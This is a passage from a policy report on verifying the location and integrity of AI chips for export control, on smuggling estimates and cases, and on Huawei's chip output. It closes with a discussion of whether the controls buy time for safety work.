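Remote attestation is an exchange between the chip and a verifier, a computer run by whoever wants the proof. It has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
2. The chip computes hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs them together with the random number, using its secret key.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's certificate, a file in which the manufacturer vouches for that chip's public key. It also checks that the manufacturer has not withdrawn the certificate.
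4. The verifier compares the hashes with the correct values for approved firmware.

The random number stops the owner from resending an old good reply. The certificate exposes a fake chip, and the comparison in the last step exposes altered or outdated firmware. Nvidia creates the list of correct values for its GPUs when it builds the firmware, and an Nvidia service does the comparison and returns a pass or fail.

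Many chips already sold can do this. James Petrie, who proposed the licensing designs, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the secret key is on the silicon itself, where it is very hard to remove. Intel runs an attestation service that accepts Nvidia's H100, singly or in groups, and the newer B200 (Intel, 2026).

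Attestation is much harder to fool than a visual inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men linked to the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the group shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers. A replica has no secret key, so it would have failed attestation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with attestation of a powered-on chip.

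### Location by signal delay

A chip produces the same signed reply in Singapore as in Shenzhen, so attestation alone does not show where it is. GPS would not help much, because its signals often can't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. The leading proposal is to time the reply instead.

A landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km a millisecond, and the signal travels out and back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 100t km from the server. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives this maximum distance as r = ½ρκc, where ρ is the round-trip time, c is the speed of light in a vacuum, and κ is the fraction of c that a signal reaches in the cable, about two-thirds for fibre.

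Suppose a company has permission to keep its chips in Singapore, and a landmark there receives a reply from one of them in 4 milliseconds. If the signal travels through fibre, the chip is at most 400 km away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre and more than 17 by radio, which is faster.

An owner can add delay to a chip's replies but cannot remove it. Congestion, a winding cable or a deliberate pause makes the chip look further away than it is. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Singapore with a bad connection. The check works only if the rules require a fast reply and treat repeated slow replies, or silence, as a reason to investigate. AI Frontiers points out that an owner who slowed the replies would produce a suspiciously large range of possible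 locations, perhaps the whole globe.

A circle with a 400 km radius around Singapore also includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the 4-millisecond reply rules out China but not Malaysia or Indonesia. More landmarks give more circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap.

Engineers can shrink the area further by accounting for delays in real networks. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical proposal, would have the landmarks first signal to one another over known distances to measure how far a message usually travels in a given time. They would then take the fastest of about 20 readings for each chip, and flag a chip only if suspicious readings persisted for hours or days.

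Estimating a chip's location from ordinary traffic gives a smaller area but a weaker proof. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler with private high-speed cables could make a chip look closer than it is, though even those cables can't carry a signal from Shenzhen to Singapore and back in 4 milliseconds. A government that expects well-funded cheating should rely on the physical limit on signal speed and put its landmarks close to the chips.

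### What the method has to trust

Timing measures the distance to the device that answers, which may not be the GPU. Most GPUs cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's CPU relays the messages. If the CPU only relays them, the measured time still includes the trip to the GPU and back. But if the CPU had a copy of the GPU's key, it could answer from Singapore while the GPU was in Shenzhen. Newer products that place the CPU and GPU close together make this harder, but the main protection is that the key never leaves the GPU.

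The verifier also has to trust the landmarks. Anyone who controls one can report false times, although *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes a way of combining readings that still works when a minority of landmarks are compromised.

Location verification also requires a list of where each chip should be. A chip can't respond to a location check while it is in a crate or a warehouse, and according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, investigations have found that smuggling typically happens in transit. If a smuggler diverts a chip before anyone has switched it on, it will never send a reply, and only a list of delivered chips would show that it was missing.

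### Trials and their errors

Researchers have tried the method on Nvidia's H100. The chips proved their identity with digital signatures, and the landmarks were servers in Google's data centres, rented through its Cloud Run service. Transformer's account gives no error figure, and Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. The trial is good evidence that the method can run on a chip already sold, but no evidence that it would withstand an owner's attempts to cheat.

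The best figures on accuracy come from other research. *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites earlier studies that located ordinary computers over the internet. One in Europe had a median error below 100 km using 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 machines, and another in the United States reached similar precision with 450 landmarks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tested rented GPUs. It located a B200 to within 79 km in an area with many landmarks, but a V100 only to within 298 km because the nearest landmark was further away.

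The figure of about 50 miles (80 km) from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocate of location verification, almost exactly matches the B200 result, but estimates would be much less accurate for a chip far from any landmark. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Even that is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

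A location error of 100 km hardly matters in Singapore, but it matters a great deal in Taiwan, which is only about 130 km from mainland China at the narrowest point of the Taiwan Strait. That distance adds only 1.3 milliseconds to a signal's round trip, and a small detour in the network could hide the difference. For such places, *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends a dense set of landmarks, or signed satellite signals received through an antenna that the owner agrees to install.

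Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to write the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $12.5 million about every 15 minutes. How long the work would take is harder to estimate. Transformer cites a six-month estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows two to four years.

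### Fingerprints in place of keys

Because these proofs depend on a key, some researchers have looked for a way to identify a chip without one. Manufacturing leaves small differences in the speed of each chip's circuits, which can serve as a fingerprint. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, made the parts of a GPU race to add to a shared counter. The order in which they finish varies from chip to chip. It also varies with a starting number that the verifier picks, so an owner can't store one fingerprint and send it again.

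The test used 24 rented H200s, with ten runs per chip for each of two starting numbers, or 480 runs in all. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

Picking one chip from 24 is much easier than picking one from 100,000, and Tee and Happel did not test whether the fingerprint survives transport, heat or age. Timing is a bigger problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the signal takes to travel. An owner who finished the calculation 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to cover the round trip to a chip 2,900 km away, which is farther than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen.

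A fingerprint needs no new hardware, which makes it attractive for chips already sold. The V100 that *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* located came out in 2017, and the method did not need Nvidia's keys. But someone must record each chip's fingerprint while an honest party has the chip. Tee and Happel would do this before sale, which is no longer possible for chips that smugglers already have.

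### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia presented its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service to help data centres keep their GPUs running. It became generally available in 2026.

The operator installs a program called an agent on each GPU server. The agent reads the chips' power use, temperature, errors and workload level, the state of the connections between them, and the versions of their drivers and firmware. It sends the readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard. The service also attests the chips every day, or whenever the operator asks. The agent cannot change the server's settings, and its source code is public, so operators can check what it collects.

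The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to indicate which country a chip was in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the current version similarly. Nvidia's own technical introduction explains the attestation in detail but does not give the method or error of the location estimate, so outsiders can't judge how accurate the estimate is.

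On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds based outside the United States would have to use the tool, which had been optional until that month. Earlier in November, Bloomberg had reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Operators can use the records in BIS audits, and Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

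At least one seller seems happy to install the tool. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026) that if promising to install it would help get sales approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, far more than any research trial but few compared with Nvidia's sales. About six times as many H200s waited in Hong Kong for Chinese approval. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which the tool can monitor but not attest. It attests only the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The limitation is in Nvidia's tool rather than in the chips, since Intel's service already attests H100s, which are also Hopper chips. TechInformed reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was looking at options for the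 older generations.

### What an unwilling operator could hide

A neocloud could buy 2,000 GPUs, install the agent on the servers holding 1,500 of them, and send the other 500 to China. The dashboard would correctly show the 1,500 passing every day, but it would not reveal that the other 500 are missing.

Someone has to compare the dashboard with the number of chips delivered. Nvidia can do this for chips it sold directly to the neocloud, but a server maker or reseller may hold the records for the rest. BIS has export filings, though Avellar and Grunewald note that these add up past shipments and do not show what is at a site now. The operator could also say the 500 chips are spares, broken units or part of an air-gapped system. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when its requirement will start or what will happen to operators that refuse.

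Avellar and Grunewald suggest a simple way to test such excuses. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a quarter of the neocloud's chips were missing, ten requests would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of them. The burden on honest operators would be small, because data centres replace faulty GPUs anyway. In one group of 1,056 GPUs, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. Embassy staff would have to learn to recognise a swapped label, and attestation could also help with that.

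The operator can also withhold the names of its customers. Fleet Intelligence can show that a chip in Malaysia is genuine, unaltered and busy, but not who is renting it. The November rule on remote access depends on who the renter is, so a cloud company's customer records are more useful for applying it than any signal from the chip.

### Confidential computing and the theft of models

On an ordinary server, the operator's administrators can read anything in memory, including the parameters of a customer's model, and so can an intruder who takes over their accounts. Confidential computing prevents this by encrypting the customer's data and programs.

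In outline, a developer protects a model by encrypting its parameters before sending them to the cloud company and keeping the decryption key. When a server starts up, its CPU and GPU attest to a service that the developer trusts. If they pass, the service sends the key into the protected area. The parameters are readable only there, so an administrator who copies the files gets encrypted data.

The protection begins in the CPU, where TDX on Intel's Xeon processors and SEV-SNP on AMD's EPYC processors encrypt the memory of a virtual machine, the walled-off part of a server that a customer rents. The GPU then extends the protected area. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts all data and commands that pass between it and the CPU, and existing CUDA programs run without changes. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its NVLink connections, but Blackwell chips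 encrypt both.

Unprotected links are a particular problem for the largest models, which don't fit on one GPU. Fully protecting a group of H100s means sending their data through the CPU, which is slow. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that encrypted transfers between GPUs become a bottleneck. It used software to imitate protected training on several GPUs. In an earlier check against a real H100, the imitation was accurate to within about 1.3% on two language models and 16% on image classifiers. Developers are therefore more likely to accept the protection for inference on a few chips than for a training run on thousands, at least on older hardware.

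This is the most useful safety feature that chip firms now sell, because it helps against theft without requiring anyone to trust a government. It stops a dishonest cloud employee or a hacker who has broken into the cloud company, but not a hacker who has broken into the developer, where staff are allowed to use the keys. It also does not stop a rival from training a new model on the protected model's answers.

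### What a chip can show about its work

The same attestation that releases a decryption key can also show an inspector what software a server loaded. Suppose a developer and a regulator agree on a training program that counts operations and stops at a limit. If the server attests that it loaded exactly that program, the regulator can rely on the count without seeing the data or the model. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on records of this kind that would show how a developer trained a model.

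But the developer has to cooperate. Confidential computing hides a customer's work from the cloud company, including any forbidden training run. A cloud company that looks for suspicious training will see less if its customers use the feature, though it can still measure power use and network traffic. The proof also doesn't cover servers that don't take part, just as Shavit's scheme doesn't cover exempt chips.

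Attesting to a program is also easier than attesting to the data it processes. A signed record may show that a known training program ran without showing whether it trained on chemistry textbooks or film reviews. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed as unsolved whether protected hardware could reliably attest to the data a chip is processing, or even to the identity of a specific chip. Tee and Happel's work shows that researchers are still looking for a reliable way to identify a chip. To check the data, an inspector would still need something like Shavit's transcripts.

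### Physical attacks

Cloud customers buy confidential computing to protect against hackers and curious administrators. Its designers mostly assumed that nobody would take the server apart, but a smuggler owns the server and can work on it for months.

In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. It requires opening the server and attaching equipment to its memory, which the team did for less than $1,000. They recovered secret keys from protected programs on Intel and AMD processors, including keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could pass off an unprotected server as a protected one. The deception also worked for attached Nvidia GPUs, which rely on the CPU for part of their protection. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of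 these features.

The GPU's own key is harder to reach because it is inside the chip. But Nvidia's confidential computing is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, according to a 2025 company document cited by Tee and Happel. They warn that someone with specialised laboratory tools might extract the key. A decoy in Singapore could then use it to answer for a GPU in Shenzhen, and the location check would fail for that chip.

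Old firmware is a weak point here, as it is for offline licensing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably not secure enough, so a treaty might need new chips.

Some of these attacks do more harm than others. One stolen CPU key can support false claims about many servers until the manufacturer discovers the theft and revokes the key, which is a serious problem for a treaty that relies on signed training records. A smuggler would need 1,000 different keys to fake the location of 1,000 registered GPUs. Extracting each key might take days of skilled work and could ruin the chip the smuggler wants to use. Location checks can therefore remain useful after someone has broken one chip, as long as the attack stays slow and expensive. Petrie and colleagues propose stronger physical protection for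 the keys in future devices.

### What AMD, Intel and Qualcomm offer

Nvidia appears to be the only one of the four firms that runs a location service for its accelerators. The method is not specific to Nvidia, and Avellar and Grunewald say AMD could also write the firmware and set up the landmarks. But the GPU needs a secure identity, and when *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared in September 2025, only Nvidia's confidential computing for accelerators was entering large-scale use. AMD's established confidential computing product is the protection in its EPYC server processors, which can host Nvidia GPUs as well as AMD's own.

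Intel sells few accelerators but has a larger part in checking other firms' chips. Its Trust Authority service attests an Intel-protected virtual machine and the Nvidia GPUs attached to it in a single procedure. An Intel engineer also co-wrote an internet standard proposed in April, *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Smith, Lopez and colleagues, 2026). The standard would use keys in a server's hardware to prove that a program is running inside an approved area. The intended customers include organisations whose data must stay in one country. If these customers start paying for proof of location, chip firms will have a reason to supply it that is unrelated to export controls.

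Qualcomm listed confidential computing among the features of its AI200 and AI250 racks when it announced them in October 2025. Customers are not due to receive even samples of the AI250 until 2027, so outside researchers have had little chance to test the claim.

### A trial that would settle the dispute

No one tried to cheat in the H100 demonstration, and Nvidia has published no results on how often Fleet Intelligence gets a location wrong. The technology still needs a blind trial in which a paid opponent tries to fool it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could run one, and the industry already wants the agency to test the technology.

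A test of location verification would need about 1,000 chips from several generations, including Hopper, spread over perhaps ten countries, with some close to a restricted border. An independent team would have a laboratory, a few months and full physical control of the servers. It would move 300 of the chips without telling the verifiers which ones, and try to make them appear to be in their old places.

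It would then matter how many moved chips go unnoticed and how often chips that haven't moved set off false alarms. If the verifiers caught all 300 moved chips, they could be 95% confident that such cheating succeeds less than about 1% of the time. If 0.1% of the chips that hadn't moved failed the check each day, a system covering 100,000 of them would raise 100 false alarms a day, more than BIS could plausibly investigate.

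The last number is the cost of each successful deception. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the value of an estimated 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. If fooling the check cost that much per chip, most smuggling would be unprofitable. If the team found a software trick that worked on every chip at almost no cost, the sceptics would be right about existing hardware, and governments would have to wait for better-protected chips or send inspectors. Either result would require testing only 1,000 chips, not deploying the check worldwide.

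## Do export controls hold, and do they slow AI in China?

Location checks are worthwhile only if many chips are diverted, and the best estimates suggest that hundreds of thousands have been. Chinese companies also rent controlled chips in other countries, which was generally legal until November 2026. China still has far less computing power than the United States, and its factories cannot close the gap soon. Whether the gap improves safety depends on how American developers use their lead.

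### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by an H100's, so a B200 counts as about 2.5. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI compute inside China and 3% of the world's.

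Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The first method gave a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gave 700,000.

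The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because each method depends on a guess. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, a rate influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also make up almost 90% of the alleged total. If Megaspeed diverted nothing, a possibility included in the model, that total would fall to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

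Other published estimates are similar but not independent. The figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 comes from CNAS (2025), which gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed its dealer method from CNAS, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

Customs records are also consistent with large-scale smuggling, though they do not prove it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 100,000 chips, but customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons.

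### What prosecutors have shown

The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 people charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The largest case involves Supermicro. The indictment, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. Prosecutors say the servers went from the United States through Taiwan to the company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. They say at least $510 million worth were shipped this way in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

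The group allegedly showed inspectors thousands of dummy servers. Surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto these servers. No court has yet tested these accusations.

Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the buyer was a Bangkok firm called OBON. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A seller could have compared those two numbers before shipping. Grunewald sees the same pattern in most known cases, where a little-known company orders far more chips than its business could use and still gets them.

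Prosecutors have proved much less than they have alleged. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in Texas in a case described in the US Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The plea deal covers 1,776 H100s thought to have reached China, about 1% of the chips in Epoch AI's list.

Singapore is pursuing a larger case against the Aperia group, which Epoch AI estimates involves about 10,000 chips. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) describes new charges of fraud and money laundering. Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. Its chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

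### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose affiliates Nvidia is still investigating, bought Nvidia servers, put them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

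The dispute is over about 50,000 chips. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. It later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of them, but did not say how many were in those warehouses. Huang has said Nvidia "counted every one". But Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

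Megaspeed denies smuggling, and *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026) quotes Nvidia saying the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". If so, it is odd that Nvidia still refuses to sell to the company. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate inspectors had felt Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

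Singapore's police also investigated whether servers sent to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's chief executive had committed an offence, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning.

The rental business is well documented, but the smuggling is unproven. A proper count of the chips could settle most of the smuggling question, and Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to inventory its GPUs. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of the missing chips are B200s, which can attest to their identity, so anyone who switched them on could check them against Nvidia's delivery records. A count without attestation would be vulnerable to the trick with the hair dryer.

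In a separate and much larger allegation, two people who know the former chief executive told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. Nobody has established how many of these chips were among Megaspeed's purchases. If the account is true and the overlap is small, it would more than double the number of chips in Epoch AI's list and support the assumption that most smuggling had gone undetected.

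### Rented chips

These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A rented chip gives a laboratory the same computing power as a smuggled one, but renting was generally legal until the November rule, and the owner can end the rental. A government that has allowed rentals can later cut them off, as Washington is now trying to do, but it cannot recall chips that are already in China.

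Rental is harder to measure than smuggling because cloud companies rarely disclose their customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates an upper limit by taking all the American AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, and subtracting those that are not for rent. The resulting limit of about nine million is several times China's likely total, so it is too loose to be of much use.

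ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented from Western clouds. A companion piece estimates that China's AI companies need 2.8 million, although its author admits to a good deal of guesswork. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 1.9 million are inside China. Subtracting that from ChinaTalk's total leaves roughly 800,000 rented, slightly more than the central estimate for smuggled chips. This is only a rough guide because the two teams counted differently, but Grunewald also concludes that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

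Smuggling and rental are therefore gaps of similar size in the controls on who may own a chip. The chip-tracking bills target smuggling, while the November rule targets rental. Closing only one gap would probably send some buyers to the other. After Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China within about three months, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch AI cites.

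### How much Huawei can make

China would not need smuggled or rented chips if it could make enough good ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their total computing power would equal that of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the four-year-old H100.

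Memory is the main limit. Huawei needs high-bandwidth memory, and China's own producers are only beginning to make it in quantity. Epoch AI reconstructs the 2026 output from the memory available for each model:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung memory, and some smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
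| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Over a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Much of the silicon also came from abroad. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* counts 2.9 million silicon dies made by TSMC, enough for about 800,000 of the older Ascend 910B and just over a million 910Cs.

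Peak arithmetic speed understates how useful Huawei's chips are for some work. When a model writes a long answer, memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. If Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also links more chips into one system than Nvidia does, although its software uses them less efficiently.

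Some advocates of controls exaggerate the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. On Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output, though even that is far more than Huawei plans.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

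Evidence from China's largest sites supports a similar conclusion. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs and used the amount of heat it could remove to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. Blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour showed which buildings were running. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would have been available to fill the buildings.

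Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger campus has about 113,000 Ascend chips in operation, equal to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The error range for Horinger alone, 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, would put that share between about 3% and 12%. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

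One site is a poor measure of a country's compute, since China could spread its chips over many smaller sites. *Geopolitics of AI* instead compares countries using customs and production data. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Horinger is still large enough to matter for safety. If Huawei's chips were as efficient in practice as on paper, the campus could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. That is ten times the forbidden run in Shavit's example and the scale of the largest runs of 2025. Chinese developers can still train models of that kind despite a shortage of chips, but the shortage limits how many such runs they can do, how many experiments they can try first, and how many people they can serve afterwards.

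Export controls have strained DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, but it has also adapted to them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model and that Western hardware still produced most of its output. According to TechNode, DeepSeek was saying by December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Serving live traffic is inference, which weaker chips handle better than they handle training.

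DeepSeek also plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. By a rough estimate based on Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building, a gigawatt would power about 560,000 of these chips, far more than the 320,000 Huawei can make in 2026, and they would provide about a quarter of the compute Colossus 2 has now.

### Whether the controls are building a rival

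Huang warns that by keeping Nvidia out of China, Washington gives Huawei the customers and money it needs to catch up. Huawei has certainly grown while Nvidia's sales there have collapsed.

| Year | What Washington allowed | What China bought from Nvidia | Huawei's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A800 and H800, slowed versions of better chips, until October | More than $9 billion in the year to October | No comparable figure |
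| 2024 | H20 | About a million GPUs | 200,000 |
| 2025 | H20 until April and again from July | H20s until the April ban; Beijing then restricted them | 800,000 |
| 2026 | H200 under licence | About 40,000 H200s since December 2025 | 1.5 million (forecast) |

The 2023 sales figure comes from congressional testimony by the policy analyst Gregory Allen, and both 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The H200 figure is Grunewald's estimate. Huawei's 2024 figure covers only one model, so the fourfold rise in 2025 may be overstated.

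The timing doesn't fit Huang's argument well. Huawei's output grew fastest in 2025, but Chinese buyers could get H20s until April of that year and had spent almost $18 billion on them since 2024. Huawei built its 2025 chips largely from foreign silicon and memory, much of it stockpiled before the April ban. Its output nearly doubled again in 2026, when Washington had reopened the market. Annual totals cannot isolate the effect of a single rule, but Huawei's output followed its supply of parts more closely than it followed American policy on Nvidia.

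A protected market does little for Huawei, which has enough customers but too few chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company has put off selling abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. For now, that also gives less reason to fear that Huawei will fill every foreign market Nvidia leaves.

The best evidence against Huang's position is what happened after Washington relented. Beijing restricted imports of the H20, and the roughly 40,000 H200s that have reached mainland China equal about 6% of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled compute. China's government evidently wants a domestic chip industry enough to turn down better foreign chips while Chinese companies wait for inferior domestic ones. Persuading Washington would not have been enough for Nvidia to keep its position in China.

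Huang's case is stronger on the past and on software. The first controls, in 2022, may have caused Beijing's distrust of American suppliers, and lifting them later would not restore the trust. Each year without Nvidia also gives Chinese programmers more reason to write for other chips. TechNode reports that DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run its models on Ascend chips, which will save other companies some of the work of switching.

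Huawei is no longer the only Chinese challenger to Nvidia. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) describes a chip from Iluvatar CoreX that beat the H200 on selected measures in the company's own tests. If Chinese factories solve their memory problem, customers and software will be ready for these firms' chips, partly because of the export controls.

### Time bought or a race fed

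On the favourable reading, the controls have slowed AI in China. China made or bought about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, and inferior chips delayed DeepSeek by months. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought millions of Nvidia's best chips. American developers can therefore test their models for longer without losing their lead, which is the benefit Amodei described.

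The unfavourable reading of the same facts looks at the longer term. On this view, the controls gave Beijing a reason to build a complete chip industry beyond the reach of American rules, and led both governments to treat AI as a contest. A forum discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, includes a forecast that China will stay behind until 2027 but has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, if it masters the most advanced lithography while the United States runs short of electricity. In that case, Washington would have gained a few years but given up much of its influence over later developments.

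Both readings predict a gap now, so chip counts cannot show which is right. The readings differ on what American developers do when the gap widens. If the controls give developers time for safety work, a longer lead over China should lead them to test for longer, or to hold models back until their faults are fixed. If the lead only intensifies a race, developers will release each model as soon as they can and use the extra months to train a bigger one.

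Someone could check this by recording how far each leading American model was ahead of the best Chinese one and how long its developer tested it before release. If the lead grew from eight months to 14 and testing grew from two months to five, that would favour the first reading, unless the developer's American rivals had also fallen behind, since a developer with no close competitor at home has less reason to rush. If the lead grew but testing stayed at two months, the controls would have slowed China without making American AI any safer. Release dates are public, but developers would have to disclose when training ended and when they first used the model internally, because a model can do harm inside a company before release.

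## Do the firms' research and free tools make advanced AI safer?

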